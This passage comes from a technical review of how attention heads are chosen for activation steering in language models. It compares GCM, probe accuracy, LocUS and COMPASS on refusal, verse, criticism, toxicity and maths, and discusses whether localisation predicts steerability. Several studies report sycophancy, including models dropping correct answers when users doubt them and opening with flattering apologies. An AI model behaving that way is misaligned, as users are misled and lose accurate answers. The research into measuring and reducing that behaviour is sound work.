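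The paper does not explain this, but the reason may be that mean steering overwrites a head's output, erasing whatever else the head was carrying, such as information about the question. If GCM's heads carry much besides style and the probes' heads carry little, strong overwriting would damage the response only when applied to GCM's heads. Adding a vector leaves the rest of the output in place, which would fit with GCM doing better under that method. Testing this explanation would require checking what the two sets of heads carry.

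### Is 5% of heads enough?

The paper's main claim about sparse steering is that steering at most 5% of heads gives a success rate of at least 80%, except for refusal on SOLAR. This means that at least one setting reached 80% for each of the other eight combinations of model and behaviour. The method of choosing heads, the kind of vector and the strength can differ between combinations.

In OLMo, the claim for verse depends on ReFT. Steering up to 5% of heads, chosen by GCM, with the difference in means succeeded at most 62% of the time. In Qwen, difference-in-means steering reached exactly 80% success for verse with 4% of heads at α = 10, but this peak is very narrow. Steering the top 5% at the same strength cut success to 22% when activation patching ranked the heads and to 44% when attribution patching did.

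Too strong a push cannot fully explain that drop, because the two rankings recovered to 56% and 64% with 9% of the heads. More likely, some of the added heads interfered with those already chosen, and later ones partly compensated. Yan and colleagues' experiments exposed this weakness of scoring heads one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is already present in the single scores, because activation patching's estimate for one component includes interaction effects as well as the effect through that component. A head's high score may therefore depend on what the other heads were doing when the researcher measured it, and steering many heads at once changes that.

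The paper also lists the best GCM setting for each of the 27 combinations of model, behaviour and vector, considering only fractions of heads below 10% and choosing the smaller fraction in a tie. In 17 of the 27, the best setting uses 6% to 9% of heads. A smaller fraction may do nearly as well, so this doesn't contradict the main claim. With the difference in means, for example, refusal in Qwen peaks at 94% with 9% of heads but reaches 90% with 5%. Getting the best results from GCM will still probably mean steering closer to 10% of heads than 5%.

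All these best figures are probably somewhat too high. A success rate of 80% is 40 responses out of 50, and chance alone could move it by about 11 points either way. Choosing the highest of several hundred such figures tends to select ones that chance has raised.

### Random heads

For criticism, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that steering a random 3% of heads can succeed every time. This happened on Qwen, using the difference in means at α = 10, the highest strength they tried. On OLMo and SOLAR, the success rate with a random 3% was at most 80% and 72%, respectively. Choosing the heads still helped on Qwen, where steering the top 3% by activation patching succeeded 98% of the time at α = 4. For criticism, then, choosing heads well mainly allows weaker steering to work.

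The researchers' explanation is that the behaviour depends on the sentiment of the user's opinion, which seems trivial to steer on these prompts. This is plausible because the word "love" or "hate" is in the prompt, where any later position can attend to it. If many heads carry that information, almost any set of a few dozen heads will include some of them.

They describe verse, by contrast, as highly localised to a minimal set of heads. Most of the results for random heads fit this description. The exception is the difference in means on Qwen at α = 10, where random heads produced verse 0% of the time at 5% of heads, 98% at 6%, and 38% at 7%. The 98% is higher than the best result from any GCM ranking on Qwen with fewer than 10% of heads, which was 96%.

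That random selection may have happened to include the few heads that matter, or many different sets of heads may be able to produce verse, with GCM finding such sets more reliably than chance does. Only the first explanation would suggest that verse is localised in particular heads. Drawing dozens of random sets at each fraction, and checking whether the successful ones share heads, would help to distinguish the two. It would also give a steadier baseline, since success rates that jump from 0% to 98% and back to 38% evidently depend heavily on which heads are drawn.

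### Steering every head

Steering all the heads at once often works as well as steering a selected few, which is a more serious problem for selecting heads. The table compares the best results for difference-in-means steering and gives the strength that produced each.

| Model and behaviour | GCM's choice of heads, under 10% | All heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 0.94 (9% of heads, α = 7) | 0.94 (α = 1) |
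| Qwen, criticism | 1.00 (2%, α = 6) | 1.00 (α = 1) |
| Qwen, verse | 0.96 (9%, α = 9) | 1.00 (α = 2) |
| OLMo, refusal | 0.96 (9%, α = 10) | 0.98 (α = 4) |
| OLMo, criticism | 1.00 (6%, α = 8) | 0.82 (α = 4) |
| OLMo, verse | 0.94 (9%, α = 10) | 0.90 (α = 2) |
| SOLAR, refusal | 0.64 (8%, α = 10) | 0.90 (α = 4) |
| SOLAR, criticism | 1.00 (1%, α = 9) | 0.98 (α = 2) |
| SOLAR, verse | 0.96 (8%, α = 6) | 0.98 (α = 2) |

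Steering all heads does as well as or better than steering selected heads in six of the nine rows. Most of the differences are one or two responses out of 50, so they mean little. The two large differences are on criticism in OLMo, where selected heads did better, and on refusal in SOLAR, where all heads did better. The SOLAR result is also an exception to the 80% claim. Selection had far more chances to find a good setting, since it was tried with three rankings, nine fractions and ten strengths, while all-heads steering was tried with only ten strengths.

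Mean steering gives a more extreme example. For verse in OLMo, the best GCM setting with fewer than 10% of heads succeeded 28% of the time. Overwriting every head succeeded at least 94% of the time at every strength from 1 to 10.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compute a separate difference-in-means vector for each token position in the prompt and add it at that position. At α = 1, this moves each head, on average, from its output under "Respond in prose" to its output under "Respond in verse". Doing this to every head comes close to giving the model the other prompt, so we should expect the model to usually write verse. We can therefore learn almost nothing about which heads matter from the success of all-heads steering.

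Steering only selected heads seems to make the strength (α) easier to set. On Qwen, steering all heads towards refusal succeeded 94% of the time at α = 1 but only 6% at α = 2. With the top 9% of heads by attribution patching, success stayed above 80% at every strength from 3 to 8. The comparison is a little unfair to all-heads steering, because the experiments included no strengths below 1 or between 1 and 2, where its usable range may lie. Still, if a practitioner guesses α wrong, the mistake is likely to do less harm with a few heads.

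*Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) selects individual dimensions of the activations to steer. Steering 10% to 30% of the dimensions kept 97% to 100% of the effect of steering all of them. As with GCM, the smaller intervention roughly matched the larger one but did not improve on it.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that steering all heads gives equivalent control on some models and tasks, but reply that these targets are simple. They expect selecting heads to become necessary for finer-grained targets, or for controlling several behaviours at once, where steering every head might fail. This is somewhat plausible, since two vectors added to the same heads can partly cancel or distort each other, and using separate heads for each behaviour might avoid that. However, the researchers did not test any combined or finer-grained target, so this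 remains a prediction.

Another reason to steer only selected heads is that changing fewer heads should disturb the model less. The success measure can only partly test this, because a response can be relevant and fluent even if the model has lost factual knowledge. In the paper's separate test of general knowledge, scores fell as the researchers steered more heads more strongly.

### Why choosing heads helps trained vectors less

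For each kind of vector, the researchers counted how often at least one GCM variant did significantly better than a baseline. Three models, three behaviours and two baselines (probes and random choice) give 18 comparisons.

| Vector | Comparisons that a GCM variant won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Mean steering | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| ReFT | 8 of 18 | 44% |

GCM has three variants and needs only one of them to win, so these shares are generous to it. The contrast between the rows is still large, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues attribute it to the supervision that ReFT receives. ReFT changes a head's output Z as follows:

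Z ← Z + Rᵀ(WZ + b − RZ)

Here R is a matrix that picks out a few directions in the head's output, and RZ gives the current values along those directions. WZ + b gives their replacements, and Rᵀ writes the difference back into the output. Training adjusts R, W and b until the model tends to answer a prose prompt with the recorded verse response. To steer at different strengths, the researchers extract a vector from the trained weights, scale it to a standard length and multiply it by α.

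The difference in means, by contrast, can only amplify a difference that already exists between a head's average outputs on the two kinds of prompt. Suppose a head's average output is (2, 1) on both prose and verse prompts. Its steering vector is then (0, 0), and multiplying it by 10 changes nothing, so it matters to avoid such heads when steering this way. ReFT can still use such a head if later layers respond to some direction in its output. Training can find that direction even if the model never uses the head to tell verse from prose.

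In Qwen, for example, steering a random 4% of heads with the difference in means produced no verse at any strength. Steering a random 4% with ReFT at α = 1 produced verse every time, matching GCM's best result.

The 44% figure probably understates how much location matters for ReFT, because in four of the 18 comparisons no way of choosing heads could have beaten the others. These four were for verse and criticism in SOLAR. For verse, ReFT's average success was 0.00 with all five ways of choosing heads. For criticism, it was between 0.56 and 0.58 with all five and barely changed with the strength or the number of heads, which suggests that the judge's scores mostly reflected differences unrelated to where the researchers steered. The range of strengths also suited ReFT badly, because many of its best results came at α = 3 or below, and steering half or all of Qwen's heads with it almost always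 failed.

Where ReFT worked, the choice of heads could still matter a great deal. For refusal in Qwen, it succeeded 100% of the time at α = 6 with the top 3% of heads ranked by attribution patching, but at most 66% of the time with random heads, at any fraction of heads or steering strength.

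## Do other ways of choosing heads work as well?

GCM chooses heads by their effect on the probability of whole responses. Other methods use signals that take less compute to measure: whether a classifier (a "probe") can detect the behaviour in a head's output, whether that output points towards particular words, or whether it changes the first word of the answer. Such a signal may be good enough, since probes did nearly as well as activation patching in GCM's tests with two of the three kinds of vector.

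### Heads that a classifier can read

When Li and colleagues probed the heads of LLaMA-7B for truthfulness, many probes did no better than guessing, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. *IDEEA* (2026) still ranks heads by probe accuracy, on the grounds that where a probe performs at chance, the difference in means is mostly noise, and adding noise disturbs the model without pushing it towards the behaviour. This is a good reason to leave out heads whose probes perform at chance, but it doesn't establish which of the remaining heads to steer.

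Selecting heads did help Li and colleagues. Their main score multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, so a model cannot do well by always declining to comment. The score was 30.5% without steering, 35.4% when they steered every head and 42.3% when they steered only the top heads, using the best strength for each. The comparison did not include randomly chosen heads, so the gain could come from steering fewer heads rather than from choosing these particular ones.

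Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, applied the rule to a narrow form of sycophancy. The model answers a factual question, the user expresses doubt, and a judge checks whether the model has changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes cut such reversals from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 and from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma 3. Adding random vectors to attention heads gave 42.7% and 45.1%, so the direction of the vector matters. Here too, the researchers randomised only the vector, not the choice of heads.

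One of their examples shows that this test is far from judging a whole response. Asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the steered model keeps to the right answer, humans, but still opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and an apology. A judge looking for deference in the whole response would probably still find it.

### Why a readable head may have little influence

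A probe measures how cleanly a head's outputs separate, but not how large the difference is. Suppose head F always outputs 0.02 on verse prompts and 0.01 on prose prompts. Head G averages 4 on verse and 1 on prose, with enough scatter that a classifier is right 90% of the time. F's probe is perfect, so F ranks higher. But adding the difference in means at α = 1 moves F by only 0.01 and G by 3. If later layers are equally sensitive to changes in either head, steering F will have almost no effect.

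Probes trained on finished responses can also select heads that detect a behaviour without causing it, a problem that matters more for diffuse behaviours. For example, a head that reacts to line breaks can perfectly distinguish a poem from a paragraph, but it may become active only after the model has started the poem.

Many heads may also hold copies of the same information. When Li and colleagues gave a single probe the outputs of all heads, its accuracy was 84.4%, barely above the 83.3% of the best single head. The model may use only some of these copies, and probing doesn't show which. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) used probes to look for signals of correctness in a model with 960 heads, and found that 526 heads were needed to cover 80% of the predictive signal. When a signal is that widespread, the top 40 heads may differ little from the next 40.

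In several experiments, accurate probes did not identify good places to steer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the best probe in a Llama model reached 78.5% accuracy, but steering the selected heads gave no gain. Genadi and colleagues found that probes on Gemma's MLP layers were up to 97.3% accurate, but steering with MLP probes made reversals slightly more common.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing a readable direction lowered a model's score on medical questions by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was apparently using the information. But pushing along that direction did not correct the model's errors. The paper also cites the opposite result, in which steering worked in places where probes could not read the behaviour. A shortlist based on probes would miss those places.

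### LocUS: heads that favour particular words

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, replace the classifier with a word list. Their method, LocUS, relies on the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. It holds one vector per token, and adding the vector for "terrible" to the final residual stream raises the score of "terrible". LocUS looks for heads whose outputs resemble combinations of such vectors:

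1. Compare texts with and without the behaviour and list the words whose frequencies differ most, up to 70 from each side.
2. Take the unembedding vectors of these words, about 140 in all.
3. Record each head's outputs on example texts, rescale them to a standard size, and find the 50 word vectors that best reproduce them when added in suitable proportions. The proportions can vary between examples, but the 50 words cannot.
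4. Calculate the share of the output that the words explain, e = 1 − (squared error ÷ squared length of the outputs).
5. Keep the heads whose share exceeds the average over all heads by more than two standard deviations.
6. At each of these heads, build the usual difference in means, then discard whatever part of it does not lie along 20 word vectors, translated into the head's own coordinates.

Suppose the only word vector points along the first axis. If a head's output is (3, 1), its best reproduction is (3, 0). The squared error is 1 and the output's squared length is 10, so e = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. A head with output (1, 3) has e = 0.1.

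Real shares are much lower. For positive and negative film reviews in DeepSeek-7B, the highest share was 0.111, and the first words chosen for that head were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series". The next head's list included "terrible", "great" and "wonderful". The score measures how well a head fits the whole list, so a head can rank first because it deals with films, regardless of how much it contributes to sentiment. The steering vector partly offsets this because it is still a difference between the two kinds of review.

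Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS with difference-in-means steering at every layer, with probe-selected heads, and with a rule from *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). That rule finds the layer where the steering vector's direction changes sharply, then picks the heads that contribute most to the vector at that layer's attention output. Unlike probe accuracy, it accounts for the size of a head's contribution. Izawa and colleagues found three such heads in each of two models. When they steered heads one by one, higher-scoring heads tended to change the model's persona more.

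In the table below, toxicity is the share of toxic responses, sentiment is the share of positive film reviews, and sycophancy is a judge's score out of 100. Lower is better throughout. The last column gives LocUS's effect on perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, here the openings of Wikipedia articles.

| Model and task | Unsteered | All layers | Probe heads | Izawa's rule | LocUS | Perplexity: unsteered → LocUS |
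|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, toxicity | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 7.2 → 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.444 | 0.552 | 0.009 | 6.8 → 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B, sycophancy | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 7.2 → 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, toxicity | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 10.7 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B, sentiment | 0.658 | 0.365 | 0.202 | 0.450 | 0.007 | 8.3 → 13.8 |
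| DeepSeek-7B, sycophancy | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 14.9 | 10.7 → 20.4 |
| Llama-8B, toxicity | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 9.4 → 14.3 |
| Llama-8B, sentiment | 0.675 | 0.318 | 0.185 | 0.518 | 0.119 | 8.5 → 13.6 |
| Llama-8B, sycophancy | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 9.4 → 11.4 |

LocUS had the lowest score in seven of the nine rows while steering at most about 5% of heads. In a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it also beat all-layer steering on every task, though the sycophancy scores were close (54.4 against 58.2). Perplexity in that model rose from 5.8 to over 9. LocUS still worked when the word list, heads and vectors all came from a separate collection of human-written comments, cutting toxicity by 75% to 99% in the three smaller models, compared with 60% to 89% for all-layer steering.

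Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, hardly changed. The largest drop was from 0.483 to 0.477. This is partly because the researchers only considered strengths that kept MMLU within 1% of its unsteered level on validation data. MMLU is also a poor guide to the quality of free text. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% for five of six personas, even at strengths where the model's writing had become incoherent.

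The rise in perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4 is less reassuring, because it means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token has almost halved. The rise occurred in the same row as LocUS's most impressive result on sycophancy, and it comes close to the researchers' limit of twice the unsteered level. The judge scored only sycophancy there, whereas the GCM experiments also required fluency. A garbled answer is unlikely to be scored as sycophantic, so some of the apparent improvement may come from damage to the model's output.

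Sycophancy in Llama-8B did not improve with any method. Across all the strengths tried for LocUS's variants and all-layer steering, the score varied by less than two points on validation data. Tallini and colleagues call this a failure of difference-in-means steering in general, which is probably too broad, because Izawa and colleagues used the difference in means at three heads of the same model, with the same source of sycophancy prompts, and scored 91.5 out of 100 on their measure of suppression without loss of coherence. The results may differ because Izawa and colleagues averaged activations over the response when building the vector, whereas Tallini and colleagues averaged over the prompt, or because of another difference in set-up.

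Tallini and colleagues say LocUS does better than probes because it ranks heads by how strongly they write the property into the residual stream. However, step 3 rescales every output to a standard size, so the score reflects the share of a head's output that fits the list, and even a head with a tiny output could score well.

Another explanation is that LocUS steers more strongly. Its total change is the same size as all-layer steering's but is concentrated on 32 to 49 heads in these models. On Mistral's film reviews, steering the heads selected by probes left perplexity at 6.8, so there may have been room to steer them more strongly. Selecting heads beat all-layer steering in all nine rows even without restricting the vector to word directions, so most of the gain comes from acting on fewer heads. Steering the same number of random heads equally strongly would show how much depends on which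 heads are chosen.

### Can a word list describe verse?

Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that LocUS works only when a property shows up as a difference in vocabulary. Toxicity and sentiment suit it well because a frequency comparison can pick out insults and words of praise. The responses were also short, at 50 to 64 tokens.

For verse, the comparison would probably yield words like "shadows" and "heartache", and steering towards them could produce gloomy prose. A researcher could add the line-break token to the list by hand, since it has an unembedding vector like any other token. But numbered lists of praise are full of line breaks too, so the heads that fit this token best might control layout in general.

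The answer is less clear for criticism. Critical responses probably use "however" and "consider" more often, and LocUS reduced sycophancy in two of the three smaller models even though sycophancy, unlike toxicity, has no distinctive vocabulary. But critical responses can also contain kind words, so a method that suppresses words of praise could make the model less polite without making it find more faults.

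### COMPASS: heads that change the first word

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) chose heads by their effect on a single token and changed the entire response. They gave models maths problems with instructions to answer briefly or directly. The steering vector at each head is the difference between its average activation on problems the model went on to answer correctly and its average activation on those the model got wrong.

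To rank the heads, the researchers compare the first words of right and wrong answers. In one model, right answers tended to begin with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Write Δp for how much more often a token begins right answers than wrong ones. A head's score is then

s = sum over all tokens of Δp(token) × (change in that token's score from steering the head)

If Δp is 0.3 for "To" and −0.3 for the dollar sign, a head that raises the score of "To" by 2 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 1 gets 0.3 × 2 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.9. The score changes are computed directly with the unembedding matrix, which avoids running the model again. However, this leaves out what later layers do with the head's output, which GCM's patched runs include. Dutta and colleagues therefore choose heads only from a band of layers near the end, where little processing remains.

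Steering eight heads raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 66.8% to 83.7%. In the paper's examples, the unsteered model gives a wrong number, while the steered one begins "To find the total milk collected", works through the steps and gets the answer right. Showing working is a property of the whole response, but here the first word seems to determine whether the model does it. A useful control would be to start the unsteered model's answer with "To" and let it continue, since this might raise accuracy by a similar amount.

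The first token can also reveal the language of a response. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts where a system instruction such as "answer in English" conflicts with a user's request for French. They used each head's contribution to the first token's score to find heads that favoured the user's instruction, then changed how much each instruction contributed through those heads. On one set of conflicts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

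Whether a response is in verse may also often be clear from its first word. Whether it criticises a poem is less likely to be clear that early, because a model can start by thanking the user for sharing the poem whether or not it goes on to praise it. If the two sets of responses begin alike, Δp is close to zero for every token and the ranking is mostly noise.

Dutta and colleagues also tested heads selected by probes, with much worse results. Steering these heads cut Llama's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. (The paper's main table gives the unsteered accuracies as 42.4% and 55.2%.) They tested three models, and accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and problem set. The exception was Llama on GSM8K, where it rose from 66.8% to 73.8%.

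These figures probably make probes look worse than they are. The researchers tried strengths from 8 to 32 standard deviations of each head's activations and reported the best, so even the weakest setting was a large push. A smaller one would presumably have left accuracy closer to the unsteered level. The probes could also pick heads at any depth, including early layers, where a large push can disrupt more of the later computation.

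The control on Llama and MATH-500 is a fairer test of the ranking because it used random heads from the same late layers at the same strength. The chosen heads reached 45.0% and the random ones 41.1%, a gap of about 20 problems out of 500. The choice of heads seems to matter, but far less than the comparison with probes suggests.

### ChainSearch: a case where no choice helped

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) report a negative result in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a model with only 3 million parameters and 22 heads. They trained it from scratch on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines six numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, it might try 6 × 75, go back, and then find 10 × 50 − 75. It writes out the whole search, including the dead ends.

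Probes could predict from the model's activations whether an attempt would succeed. By the end of the text, they scored a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. The researchers then steered the heads whose average activations differed most between successful and failed attempts. They tested several numbers of heads on 512 problems, and the selected heads had no consistent advantage over random ones.

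This is weak evidence against selecting heads by activation difference, because nothing else worked either. If steering along the tested directions doesn't improve the answers, a good ranking of heads will look no better than a bad one. In the main comparison, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe vectors corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Even vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely did not help consistently.

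The contrast with COMPASS probably arises because Dutta and colleagues' models could solve more problems by writing out the steps, and steering got them to do so. The ChainSearch model already writes out its steps on every problem, so steering could not switch it to a better way of answering.

### Long texts and short answers

The tests differ in what the model writes and in how much of it the score takes into account:

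| Study | Basis for choosing heads | What the model writes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Effect on the probability of recorded responses | Free text | Behaviour, relevance and fluency |
| Izawa and colleagues | Contribution to the layer's steering vector | Free text in a persona | Persona and coherence |
| Tallini and colleagues | Fit to a word list | 50 to 64 tokens of free text | Toxicity, sentiment or sycophancy |
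| Li and colleagues | Probe accuracy | Short factual answers | Truth and informativeness |
| Genadi and colleagues | Probe accuracy | Short factual answers | Whether a correct answer survives a challenge |
| Dutta and colleagues | Effect on the first token | Worked solutions, often over 100 tokens | The final answer |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Difference in activations | Written-out searches | The final answer, or whether the next step leaves a solution possible |

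Only the first three rows concern free text judged for its character. The maths solutions can be longer than Tallini and colleagues' responses, but a solution with the right final number scores full marks whatever its style.

The figures in these studies cannot be directly compared. A 99% fall in positive reviews and a 17-point gain in maths are on different scales, and suppressing a behaviour is generally easier than producing one, since damaged text can be counted as a success. The studies also use different models, vectors and ranges of strength. Even within a single study, the same selection rule can do well on one behaviour and badly on another. In DeepSeek-7B, probe-selected heads cut positive reviews by 69% but raised toxicity by 38%.

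Neither Tallini and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues compared their rule for choosing heads with GCM. The 50 verse pairs from the GCM experiments would allow a direct comparison, because they provide texts for building a word list and the first tokens of both kinds of response. A researcher could rank the heads by each rule, steer the same number of heads with the same kind of vector, tune the steering strength separately for each rule, and have the same judge assess all the responses.

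## Does locating a behaviour show where to steer it?

Researchers use GCM, probes and word lists to find the components that carry a behaviour, and infer that those are the components to steer. This inference assumes that the model uses what the component carries, that adding a steering vector there will change the behaviour, and that steering there works better than steering elsewhere. Each assumption can fail, and the best-known failure concerns facts.

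### Tracing facts and editing them

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP outputs in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rose to 0.462, those layers would have restored half of the loss, for a tracing effect of 0.5.

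The researchers changed facts with ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to change there. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

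The last two figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the final one, so most of the variation is probably between that layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. The rest of the experiments, which used four editing methods on five versions of the task, provide better evidence. In those, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to predict, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

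Tracing helped most when the edit closely resembled it. In that version, the researchers edited the model to give the true answer to the same noisy prompt that tracing uses, but tracing still added only about 3 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have contributed, so a layer can be a good place to change a fact even if it doesn't hold that fact. They also note that tracing had been useful for drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

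### What GCM adds

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues credit Hase and colleagues with showing that sparse control of facts does not require localisation, and describe their own findings as stronger. They have a point, because heads chosen by patching steered better on average than heads chosen at random. But steering every head often worked as well as steering the heads chosen by patching, so their results don't show that control requires localisation.

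The two studies also tested different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether a larger score predicts a more successful edit. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered only the top heads in each ranking, which shows whether those heads work better than randomly chosen ones but not whether higher scores predict more successful steering. A further experiment could test this by steering the top 5% of heads, then the next 5%, and so on, tuning the steering strength for each group. If GCM's scores predict steering success, success should fall steadily from one group to the next.

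GCM's scores may be a better guide to where to steer than causal tracing. GCM's patch replaces a head's output with its output from the verse prompt, and difference-in-means steering at α = 1 adds the average of that same change. The score is therefore close to a test of steering one head at a time. Causal tracing restores a fact under noise, which is quite unlike rewriting weights to insert a false one.

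Researchers also reason in the opposite direction. When steering a component changes a behaviour, they conclude that the model produces the behaviour there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines how much such a result proves, and proposes judging a location by the best possible intervention there. This matters for GCM's comparisons, because steering a few random heads in Qwen produced verse with a trained vector but not with the difference in means. Steering may therefore fail at a location because of the vector used, and even when it succeeds, it may work equally well in many other places.

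### Sign errors: easy to locate, sometimes hard to change

A mathematical sign is a much simpler target than verse, since it occupies one token. When Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, it got 323 instead of 83 because it wrote one minus where a plus belonged. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied such errors in five models, on determinants and integration by parts.

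They replayed each model's own solution up to the wrong sign. At every layer, they used the logit lens, which applies the final unembedding matrix to the residual stream as if that layer were the last, and recorded how far the wrong sign was ahead of the correct one. This lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and task. They then picked the late MLP layers that contributed most to the lead and subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream there.

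The table shows the share of the model's wrong minus signs that flipped to a plus at the highest of three steering strengths. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 sign in 923.

| Model | Determinant errors that peak late | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration by parts | Role of main layer on determinant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% | Stamp |
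| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% | Unclear |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% | Amplifier |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% | Amplifier |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% | Stamp |

Phi's errors peaked late more consistently than any other model's, but steering flipped almost none of them. The researchers used a first batch of 1,000 cases to choose the layers and set the criteria, then predicted this result before scoring the main test cases. Their headline range for steering success, 4% to 93%, covers only the main test cases, and the 93% is based on only 14 errors.

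The last column describes how a layer contributes to the sign. A "stamp" layer pushes towards minus regardless of which sign the model writes. In Qwen, layer 75 pushed towards minus by 0.72 logits (the units of the model's token scores) even in errors where the model wrote a plus. An "amplifier" layer reinforces the sign that is already ahead. In Llama, layer 79 added 2.99 logits to the plus when the model wrote a plus.

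Agarwal and colleagues argue that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers, but their results don't support this well. Llama, which they call a pure amplifier, flipped more often than Qwen, the purest stamp, on both tasks. Phi's other properties explain its resistance better than the distinction between stamps and amplifiers does. On determinants, the sign Phi wrote typically led the alternative by 17.8 logits, making it more than 50 million times as probable. About 15 layers contributed to that lead, and removing the contributions of the top 15 lowered it by only 1.34 logits.

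Whether Phi is well localised also depends on what counts as localisation. The study calls Phi the best-localised model because its decisions peak at a consistent depth. But if localisation means that a few components produce the behaviour, Phi is poorly localised, since its sign comes from a broad band of layers. Measuring how many components contribute might have shown in advance that Phi would be difficult to steer. The results show clearly that knowing *when* a model settles on an output is not enough to steer it. They are weaker evidence against methods that score separate components.

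A second problem is that even a perfectly localised component may carry something other than the intended target. Subtracting the minus direction in Llama's determinants also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs into errors but left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, so the direction represented "minus" rather than "mistake". GCM's haiku pairs carry a similar risk, since a high-scoring head may only pass on the user's dislike of the poem.

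The logit lens can also point to the wrong depth. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered six models on 12 short tasks, such as giving antonyms and past tenses. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, but the answer became readable through the lens only around layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering succeeded even though the answer was not readable at any layer. In only three, the answer was readable but steering failed. Steering and reading each needed only 10% accuracy to count as successful, and a more flexible probe found the answer in five of the ten cases. Still, someone who steered where the answer first became readable would have intervened about 20 layers too late. For sign errors, interventions at control layers had no effect, so the best depth evidently varies with the task or the method.

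### Where a value sits and how the model uses it

Even when researchers find exactly where a model stores a piece of information, the rest of the computation may involve anything from one connection to many interacting ones. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) showed this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using a puzzle in which a model reads a series of moves and writes down the current state after each. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on which moves occurred and in what order.

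The researchers altered the model's internal record of this bit at the token that states it, leaving the visible text unchanged. If the model uses the record, it should apply the next move to the altered value. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another with a different rule for updating the bit. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. One or two directions in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream accounted for nearly the whole effect.

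In one version, the altered value then reached the next state mainly through a single attention connection at layer 22, and cutting that connection removed 94% of the effect. In the other, cutting any single component removed at most 24% of the effect, and cutting a route of four connections removed 68.7%. The two versions used the same base model, training method and format, so it wasn't obvious from the task which would have the concentrated route.

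A search for one crucial connection would therefore succeed in one version and fail in the other, although editing the stored value worked in both. Similarly, the instruction to write in verse may have a compact representation at a few prompt tokens, while many heads carry it into the response, each with a small score. GCM ranks those heads, so a flat ranking would not rule out a compact representation of the instruction.

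### Natural values and steered ones

Patching and steering also insert different kinds of values into the network. A patch inserts an output that the component produced on another prompt, whereas a steering vector is an average multiplied by a strength. The strengths that work can be far outside the natural range.

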